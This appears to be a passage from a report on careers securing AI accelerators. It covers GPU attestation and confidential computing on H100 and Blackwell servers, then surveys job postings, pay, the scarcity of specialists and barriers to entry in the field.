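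A chip designer may also have to secure the chip against its owner. On a company's own servers, the root of trust protects the owner, but a chip that has to prove its location to a regulator must keep its signing key secret from the owner.

### Tamper-resistant devices

Engineers of security modules and smart cards assume that the attacker has the device, which prepares them to work on chips that must report truthfully about their owner. They also ask how much an attack would cost.

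In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a reply confirms that a physical attacker could read the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs. It adds that an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to get, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. A tamper specialist would treat these as obstacles that may become easier to overcome. TEE.fail made tapping DDR5 memory cheap, although DDR5, unlike NVLink, is a public standard, and second-hand analysers for it exist.

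*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Manifold Labs network that rents out GPU servers belonging to anonymous owners and aims to protect customers' model weights from those owners. Yet the network's launch script puts the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, which on Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted inside a machine that the owner can open. The network also ties each virtual machine to the IP address it first attested from, which makes the virtual machine harder to move or copy but doesn't show whether anyone has opened the server's case.

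Experience with TPMs is useful too. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that a confidential virtual machine's report certifies what code is running but not where. They combine it with evidence from the same physical machine's TPM, so that a customer can tell the machine is in a trusted data centre. This is a good defence against an attacker who mixes reports from different machines, but it wouldn't help if the data-centre operator were the attacker.

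A security module holds only a few keys and can erase a 256-bit key almost instantly. An H100 can hold 80 GB of unencrypted data in its HBM. Overwriting all of it at about 3 TB per second would take roughly 27 milliseconds, and would work only if the GPU still had power and could execute the command. Cutting the power is simpler, but memory chips can keep some of their data for a while afterward, especially when cold. A tamper specialist therefore has to learn how HBM packages are built before deciding how early a sensor must detect an intruder.

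### Attesting an eight-GPU server

Suppose an engineer runs an attestation service for confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX. An AI developer asks her to attest a server with eight H100s before it receives the key to a model's weights. She can reuse a good deal:

- Her service sends a fresh random number and checks that the report contains it. WhatsApp's system originally lacked this, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its report indefinitely.
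- It reads the CPU's patch level from signed evidence that compromised firmware can't forge. WhatsApp's system had trusted the level that the firmware claimed.
- It compares the virtual machine's boot measurements with values calculated in advance.
- It releases a key only if every check passes, and only to processors on an approved list.

Her first new decision is what counts as the server. In Protected PCIe mode, the virtual machine controls eight GPUs and four switches. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that the verifier for this mode counts the devices and checks their settings. It then attests the GPUs, followed by the switches, and checks that everything is connected as expected. It sets the GPUs to their ready state only after these steps.

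She also has to rewrite her policy. Intel accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an overall result and details for each GPU (Intel, 2026), but policies written for a single GPU look for those details in a different place. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so seven healthy GPUs could pass while the eighth was missing. To prevent this, her policy should require eight different device identifiers.

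Next, she has to combine the evidence. Intel checks the CPU's report itself, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and returns both results in one signed token. Patidar and colleagues instead put the GPU report inside the data that the CPU signs. This ties the GPU report to a particular virtual machine, but it fails if someone has stolen the CPU's attestation key, as in TEE.fail. She also has to handle the switches, because Intel's request format is for GPU evidence. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the GPUs and switches respond to separate random numbers, so the customer has to trust that the program in the virtual machine requested evidence from devices in the same server.

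According to the same example, the policies for this mode are built in and can't be configured. If the engineer wants a stricter rule, such as a higher minimum firmware version, she has to enforce it in her own service. She also depends on NVIDIA's service. If it doesn't respond, Intel issues no token, and the random number can expire during a long delay.

She then has to decide how to treat failures. Suppose each device has a 0.1% chance of failing its check for a harmless reason. In a server with 12 devices, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%, so a company that restarted 1,000 such servers would see false alarms on about 12 of them. In a rack with 120 attested parts, the chance rises to about 11%. Because Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs together, one bad GPU keeps the other seven out of service. A rule that ignores occasional failures would save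 money, but it would give an attacker a way in. It is safer to withhold the key, retry automatically and call a technician if the failure persists.

The engineer must also choose how often to repeat the check. A single check at start-up is typical, but NVIDIA's release notes recommend regular ones. Manifold Labs repeats it about every 72 minutes, which produces 160 GPU reports a day from one server. Repeating the check can detect a replaced GPU or a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked, but not an attacker who has exploited a bug in approved firmware since start-up.

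Finally, the specialist has to ask who can open the server. Unencrypted NVLink may be acceptable in the developer's own guarded building. If a stranger owns the server, she should recommend Blackwell GPUs, which can encrypt the link. The attestation code for a single GPU wouldn't have to change, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

Before release, she should test how the system handles failures, as Trail of Bits recommends. She could remove a GPU, replay an old report, start one GPU in developer mode and block access to NVIDIA's service, checking each time that the key stays locked.

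### Showing competence in public

Attestation software is the easiest place to contribute. NVIDIA welcomes outside contributions to its public nvTrust repository, which contains attestation tools, the multi-GPU verifier and scripts for setting up confidential virtual machines. But its *CPP SDK Examples* page lists the older Python examples as deprecated, and NVIDIA describes a C++ kit, still in alpha, as the successor to the Python tools, so the C++ kit is probably the better choice for a newcomer.

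Companies can also publish their own tools. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced a Go library that collects attestation evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and from switches. Such code shows that its developers understand attestation, but gives little indication of whether they could find a flaw in a GPU. Caliptra and OpenTitan offer a better test for chip designers, because outsiders can read and improve the circuit designs.

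A published measurement is most convincing when someone else can repeat it. NVIDIA's B300 benchmark lists the driver, firmware, kernels and the two code changes NVIDIA made to the serving software. An independent engineer could rent similar hardware, repeat the test and publish the scripts. This would also address the shortage of results from people with no commercial interest in them.

Disclosed vulnerabilities are stronger evidence of skill, particularly when the report explains the fix. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings from 12 weeks of work, eight of them rated high severity. Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. Readers can judge both the auditors' reasoning and Meta's response.

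Standards work suits people who are good at defining exactly what an attestation report means. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses terms from the IETF's working group on remote attestation and a data format called CoRIM to share the expected values. NVIDIA's engineers have complained of gaps in the standards for attestation policies. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list and propose fixes.

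### What outsiders cannot do alone

A beginner can learn to check certificates and write policies on an ordinary computer, but needs supported hardware to produce real evidence. NVIDIA's small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, has a Blackwell GPU but doesn't support confidential computing, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition does support it and is probably cheaper than a B200, though the buyer also needs a server processor with TDX or SEV-SNP.

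A specialist can practise attestation on a rented confidential virtual machine, but studying what a malicious host can see requires control of the host, which the cloud provider keeps. Gu and colleagues needed their own server for this research.

Some work needs the vendor's help, however much money the researcher has. Outsiders can't run modified GPU firmware without NVIDIA's signature or look up what an undocumented register does. Auditors of a company's service need its cooperation too. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed WhatsApp's system, working mainly from source code. Tapping NVLink or probing HBM would require specialised equipment and GPUs the researcher can afford to destroy.

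### What practitioners say about the work

Several practitioners have given first-person accounts of this work, but these describe projects rather than career changes, so they are only indirect evidence of how hard it is to move into the field.

Trail of Bits puts less weight on GPU knowledge than the gaps above suggest. Its auditors attribute the flaws they found to mistakes in implementation and deployment, and advise teams to get hundreds of details right. On that view, a careful enclave engineer already has most of the skills needed. That view needs some caution, though, because the system they audited was missing GPU checks, and because they were more likely to find flaws in code they could read than in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

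Egan sees more new engineering to do, and also says that companies will adopt protections only if their existing code keeps working. Nertney, one of the two NVIDIA engineers who spoke at the CC Summit, has spent nearly 15 years on accelerator hardware, so he seems to have come to security from accelerators rather than the other way round. He and his colleague mostly describe difficulties that arise between products and companies, such as inconsistent implementations of the same standard, which could still be hard for someone who knows one chip thoroughly.

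Sometimes the obstacle is missing vendor support rather than a lack of skill. In the forum thread on Blackwell, a user who had set up a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs couldn't get NVLink to appear or find any public documentation. NVIDIA replied that support would come in a later release. After the 590 driver came out, the user reported that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption.

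## Where these specialists are in demand, and whether they are scarce

Few people have spent a career securing AI accelerators, so AI employers mostly hire from cloud companies, chip makers and security firms. Job advertisements are the best public record of what these employers want and will pay, but they don't show who was hired. An employer may also leave an advertisement up after filling the post, or use one advertisement to fill several posts.

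### AI developers

Anthropic is hiring partly because it is taking over work that cloud companies used to do for it. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security*, explains that the company is expanding into its own data centres and partners' sites, where it has to check each machine's firmware and start-up chain itself. The manager would lead a team doing this and earn $485,000 to $625,000 a year.

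Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* post is more typical. The company's page lists the salary range as $405,000 to $405,000. The engineer would design secure boot for CPUs, switches and baseboard management controllers, build attestation systems and look for flaws in firmware, without slowing training. Anthropic requires hands-on experience with secure boot, measured boot and attestation. It prefers, but does not require, at least eight years in systems security and experience working on AI infrastructure.

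Three other Anthropic posts divide the work more finely:

- Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration* is for someone to write the software that reads attestation evidence and decides whether a machine may run a workload. The job includes proving that debugging ports are off and that the links between machines are what they claim to be.
- Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) is for an attacker, who must also make sure that each flaw stays fixed. Experience of fault injection and side channels is an advantage, as are five or more talks at leading security conferences.
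- Anthropic's *Supply Chain Security & Assurance Lead* is for someone to vet suppliers and components before the hardware arrives. The advertisement says that "this function does not exist today".

OpenAI needs people to secure hardware that it designs itself. Its *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* role covers a machine's whole life, from the first threat model to the factory, repairs and disposal. OpenAI asks for seven years' experience or exceptional accomplishments. It asks for ten years' experience for a more senior post, platform architect, which involves working with chip designers and foundries as well as on secure servers. The *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* would build the systems that check a new server before it can run anything.

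### Chip makers and cloud companies

NVIDIA's *Senior Security Architect* (2026) would design the root of trust for the company's chips, including those for servers, cars and games consoles. The company asks for eight years' experience and knowledge of how large chips are designed. For its *Senior Hardware Security Architect, GPU*, it asks for only three to five years of hardware development. This architect would review designs and write tests that run on a model of the GPU before the chip exists.

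The start-ups want engineers with a broader range of skills. Cerebras, whose chips are the size of a whole silicon wafer, wants a *Hardware / Low Level Security Engineer* (2026) to work on everything from the Linux kernel down to secure boot and attestation, and asks for a background in mechanical or electrical engineering. Fractile, a British designer of inference chips, wants a *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) with strong C and Rust to build the chain of trust from each controller up to the rack, often before the hardware exists.

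Neurophos, which is developing a chip that computes with light, gives a commercial reason for hiring these specialists. Its *Principal Platform Security Architect* (2026) says that the largest cloud companies won't deploy an accelerator they can't verify. A start-up without attestation would then have trouble selling to its most important customers, however fast its chip.

The cloud companies' own hiring is less visible, although Google's Titan chips and Microsoft's part in Caliptra show that both employ such specialists. The nearest comparison is a post at NVIDIA to lead the security of its own cloud and data centres and spread the use of confidential computing for sensitive AI work. A listing that appears to be for the same post offered $272,000 to $431,250, with applications open until at least 10 May 2026.

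| Employer and post | Place | Base pay per year | Last known to be open, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, platform hardware | San Francisco, New York, Seattle | $405,000 | 12 November |
| Anthropic, platform integration | San Francisco, New York, Seattle | $405,000 | May |
| Anthropic, offensive hardware | San Francisco, New York, Seattle | $320,000–405,000 | 31 August |
| Anthropic, supply chain | Same cities, or partly remote | $320,000–405,000 | May |
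| Anthropic, manager | San Francisco, Seattle | $485,000–625,000 | 3 September |
| OpenAI, own hardware | San Francisco | $230,000–385,000 | 22 November |
| OpenAI, platform architect | Remote in the US | $293,000–490,000 | 6 August |
| OpenAI, host assurance | San Francisco, Seattle | $293,000–385,000 | 24 June |
| NVIDIA, root of trust | Five US sites | $184,000–356,500 | 11 July |
| NVIDIA, GPU security | Santa Clara | $152,000–287,500 | 14 August |
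| Cerebras | Sunnyvale or remote | Not stated | 24 June |
| Fractile | London or Bristol | Not stated | 21 July |
| Neurophos | Austin or Sunnyvale | Not stated | 13 August |

Only two of these posts are known to have still been listed in November. OpenAI had the post for its own hardware on its website. Anthropic's $405,000 post was on a third-party site, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, whose *Platform Hardware Security* entry could be out of date. The other posts may have closed since the dates in the table. Most of these employers also offer shares, so a successful candidate would earn more than the base pay.

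### Governance start-ups, researchers and governments

Lucid Computing is a San Francisco start-up that builds systems for proving where and how an AI workload ran. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware Engineer* entry, from early August 2026, describes a job at Lucid designing verifiable computation for GPUs, writing attestation software and working with chip makers. It gives no salary. Lucid also supervises research fellows through MATS, a training programme in AI safety. MATS's *Lucid Computing* suggests projects including attacking confidential computing with physical access to the machine and testing location proofs on real networks.

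Some university specialists already work on the subject. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues) has ten authors, including AI governance researchers and academics who study attacks on chips. The paper is evidence of interest in the subject, but not of how many jobs there are.

Government demand is the hardest to judge because much of it depends on how the Commerce Department would apply the Chip Security Act. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". A hardware security specialist could, for example, tell the department whether an owner could fake a location report. But if the department relied on audits, it would mainly need inspectors.

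### What would count as scarcity

Specialists are scarce if employers who offer good pay still can't find enough competent people, worthwhile work goes undone as a result, and the supply can't grow quickly. High pay, a small field or difficult hiring don't by themselves show scarcity, because each can have other causes.

High pay may reflect the employer's wealth rather than a scarcity of specialists. Anthropic offers the same pay range to its supply-chain lead, who spends much of the time on contracts and audits, as to its offensive hardware engineer. At OpenAI, pay for the post covering the company's own hardware starts $63,000 lower than for the host assurance post, which is open to people from a wider set of backgrounds. Neither company seems to pay extra for the rarest hardware skills, though shares and signing bonuses could hide a difference.

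A small field can have enough people for the jobs available. If, for example, 200 people can secure GPU firmware and employers have 150 posts for them, every post can be filled. If employers then open another 150 posts, 100 will stay empty. One company can fill its own posts by paying more, but it takes those people from other employers. The shortage ends only when more people learn the skills or employers find a way to manage with fewer specialists.

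Hiring can also be difficult because the employer insists on one city, interviews slowly or wants an unusual combination of skills. Fractile lists optional extras ranging from attestation protocols to security certification and GPU experience. It says that "very few candidates tick every box" and that it doesn't expect anyone to have them all.

### Is demand growing?

The best evidence of demand for these specialists is that AI developers are doing work they didn't do before. Anthropic is moving from rented to self-run machines, and OpenAI now designs chips. Both changes create permanent jobs, because somebody has to keep checking the firmware as long as the machines run.

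However, some of this growth is work moving between employers. If Anthropic hires ten people to check machines that a cloud company's staff used to check, the industry may need fewer than ten more specialists. The cloud company still has other customers, so it can't simply let ten people go, but it may be able to hire more slowly.

Counting advertisements can also exaggerate the growth. Anthropic's *Platform Security Engineering* post for an auditor, from February 2026, opened with almost the same description as the offensive hardware post in July. Anthropic may have wanted a second person or may have been advertising the same job again. There is no public count of such posts over several years, so it is unclear how fast demand is rising. Still, it is very likely growing at least somewhat, given the new data centres and chips.

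### Do few people have the skills?

Paar and Rummel (2024) report high demand for people who can reverse-engineer chips, that is, work out a chip's design from the finished product. They also report that the US and EU have spent substantial sums on training a chip security workforce. Reverse engineering is only one of the relevant skills, but researchers need it when a GPU maker keeps its design secret.

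The larger workforce studies are much less specific. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites a forecast that the US chip industry would fail to fill 67,000, or 58%, of its new jobs. About 26,400 of those unfilled jobs are for technicians, and the forecast doesn't separate security specialists from other engineers. It also predates the CHIPS Act of 2022, which increased demand for chip workers. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports an industry forecast that chip companies will need a million more skilled workers worldwide by 2030, most of whom would design or make chips rather than secure them.

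Other studies fail to measure demand for these specialists for different reasons. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* deliberately covers only the factories that make the chips. FICS Research's *Hardware Assurance Survey Results* is closer to the subject, but its 176 participants from government, industry and universities answered questions about research priorities, not vacancies. In hardware security, they gave the highest priority to finding vulnerabilities in chips, including leaks, hidden circuits and openings for fault attacks. Built In's *Billions of Investment in Advanced Chips, but Who Will Build Them?* lists "chip-to-cloud security architects" among five roles in high demand, but this is the trade publication's judgement rather than a measurement.

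There appears to be no public survey of people who can secure AI accelerators, and no count of graduates entering the field each year. It is plausible that few people have the skills, because the work combines cryptography, firmware and chip design. But nobody has shown how few, or compared their number with the number of jobs.

Data on how long employers take to fill these posts would help, but only fragments exist. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* post was already on a job site around the end of January 2026 and was still on the Opportunities Board more than nine months later. Anthropic may not have found anyone, or it may have been hiring several people one after another. An apparently earlier listing for the post gave a salary range of $405,000 to $485,000. If that listing did come first, Anthropic has since removed the top of the range. An employer desperate to fill the post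 would be more likely to raise the top than to remove it, unless it had moved the more senior work to a separate post.

### Could other engineers replace them?

Employers' demands for seven to ten years' experience suggest that a newcomer couldn't take over quickly. *Has the Chips Act Been Dealt a Bad Hand?* (2023), by the labour-data company Revelio Labs, supports this for hardware engineers in general. It found that manufacturing engineers from other industries had many of the skills chip companies wanted, but that the pool of potential hardware engineers was limited, probably because the work needs industry-specific expertise.

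The best argument against a shortage is that employers' advertisements are open to people from related fields. For its host assurance post, OpenAI asks for deep expertise in at least one of several areas, including digital certificates, hardware security modules and secure boot. An engineer who has run a bank's key management service could therefore apply without having worked on a GPU. NVIDIA requires three to five years of experience for GPU security, which suggests that it expects to teach part of the job. Anthropic doesn't insist on AI experience, so it can recruit from anyone who has secured servers at scale.

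Whether these specialists are scarce depends on the work. An experienced server-security engineer could probably learn to run an attestation service for GPUs within months, because much of their existing knowledge carries over. Training a good software engineer to design a root of trust or inject faults into a chip would take much longer, because mistakes in silicon are expensive and practice requires equipment that most engineers don't have.

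Employers may also need fewer specialists for each task. Neurophos has hired an outside company to supply its root of trust, so its own architect will oversee the work and fit the result into the chip. One supplier can serve many chip makers, and Caliptra lets companies share a root-of-trust design. Anthropic prefers candidates who have used language models to automate security assessments. If those tools work well, one auditor could cover more firmware, though someone would still have to check the findings.

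### Would one more specialist change anything?

Hiring a specialist makes the most difference when the work would otherwise go undone, so the value of one more specialist depends partly on whether specialists are scarce. Suppose the best candidate for a post would find ten serious flaws a year and the runner-up would find eight. The employer finds two more flaws a year by hiring the best candidate, or ten more if no one else could fill the post.

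Anthropic's supply-chain role is the strongest example of work that would otherwise go undone, because nobody at the company was running that function. The first person in the role could decide which components Anthropic refuses to buy. The manager role is similar, since Anthropic warns that its scope is "broader than the headcount".

A specialist may still have little effect if their job doesn't let them fix the main problem. An engineer at an AI developer can find a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware but needs NVIDIA to fix it. Better attestation doesn't protect a copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop. The same person could therefore have much more effect in one job than in another, which is a reason to choose the post carefully.

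### What 80,000 Hours advises

*AI hardware*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the most detailed public advice for people considering this kind of work. It recommends the path to those who already have the expertise, particularly if they are willing to move into AI governance, but warns that becoming an expert "will not be a good fit for most people". The path requires strong mathematics and science, and industry employers typically expect a degree in computer engineering. Someone who hasn't started yet should choose it only if especially keen or well suited.

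The review covers AI hardware as a whole, with security as one useful speciality among several. It dates from 2023, and a copy from July 2026 shows no revision date. Its estimates of the field's size are still from mid-2023: about 3 to 12 full-time equivalents forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 on other work related to governing computing power. Erich Grunewald, who wrote the review, made these estimates by asking around and counting the people he knew of, and he included only people motivated by existential risk. The estimates are of little use for judging how many engineers can secure a GPU in 2026.

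Researchers told Grunewald that the field strongly needed hardware expertise, but it was less clear whether it needed many more people or only a few. Nobody in the field was an expert on some topics, so a single person could be very valuable. Grunewald discloses that he works for IAPS, the think tank that has recommended location verification for chips, so he has a professional interest in more people joining the field. He also warns that restricting access to chips could raise international tensions or concentrate power, and that hardware experts could end up making AI chips cheaper and speeding up AI development.

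The review treats jobs at chip makers and cloud companies mainly as a way to gain skills, and warns that the pay can make it hard to leave for policy or research. It suggests saving more than usual or donating earnings above a threshold. This advice makes sense for someone who wants to work on governance, but it undervalues jobs at chip makers for someone who wants to stop weight theft, because only the chip makers can change the silicon.

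### Influence, publication and conflicts of interest

At an AI developer, a specialist can decide which checks a machine must pass before it receives the weights of a leading model. These decisions take effect immediately, but mostly within that one company. As large customers, developers also have some influence on vendors, and Anthropic expects its manager to push suppliers for fixes and take part in standards bodies. A specialist can often publish through those bodies, or disclose a vendor's flaw once there is a fix, but the details of the company's own defences usually stay secret.

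At a developer, security conflicts with speed. Anthropic wants recommendations on new computing sites to accept "bounded risk rather than perfect-or-nothing gates", and asks its supply-chain lead to protect the company "without killing the deal". Both requests are reasonable, since no site is perfectly secure. But the person who judges the risk works for a company that needs the computing power, and may find it hard to say no.

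A vendor's engineer can improve every chip in a generation, including those that customers would never have thought to check. The improvement takes years to reach customers because the design has to be ready long before the chip is. NVIDIA's engineers publish white papers and give talks, but the company keeps most of its firmware closed. It also has an interest in how buyers and lawmakers see the product. If Congressman Foster is right that NVIDIA privately considered chip tracking feasible, an engineer there could know the answer to that important public question without being free to share it.

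A specialist in government could influence the rules for every exported chip, whoever made it. Officials don't have to sell chips or meet a launch date, and governments normally publish their rules and invite comments on them. But officials depend on companies for technical information, much of it confidential, and governments weigh their advice against trade and foreign policy goals. Officials may hope to work later for a company they now regulate, especially when it pays several times as much.

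Governance start-ups such as Lucid profit if governments require the proofs they sell. MATS says that Lucid also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which country a chip is in. Engineers at such a company may know the technology best, but a regulator should ask someone else to test it. University researchers are usually freest to publish, including results that embarrass a vendor, but they have less access to closed designs and may rely on vendors or governments for funding and equipment.

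### Barriers to entry

Location excludes many candidates. Most of the posts with published pay are in a few American cities. OpenAI expects people in its two San Francisco roles to be in the office three days a week, and Neurophos wants its architect on site full-time. Anthropic asks staff in most jobs to be in the office at least a quarter of the time. OpenAI's architect and Cerebras's engineer can work remotely, though the OpenAI post is only for people in the US. Fractile is the only employer in the table hiring in Britain.

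Nationality can affect hiring even at a private company. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the United States. OpenAI therefore warns that candidates for its hardware post may need a particular legal status. Fractile says some of its roles involve similar checks under British, American and other rules. Anthropic sponsors visas but can't do so for every role or candidate.

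None of the company advertisements in the table mentions a government security clearance. By contrast, most US federal jobs are open only to citizens, and work with classified intelligence requires a clearance that can take months to get. These requirements make it harder for the US government to hire foreign specialists, even those who already work on the same chips at an American company.

Experience is the other obstacle, because nearly all the posts are for mid-career specialists. Short programmes offer a way to start. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware Assurance Programme* entry describes six days in Cambridge in 2026 for 20 engineers, researchers and students, who would build tamper-evident enclosures and attestation protocols for AI chips. The programme paid their costs and a £1,500 stipend, and participants could seek up to $10,000 to continue their projects. A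 working prototype would give an employer something to judge, although six days of work can't replace eight years of experience.
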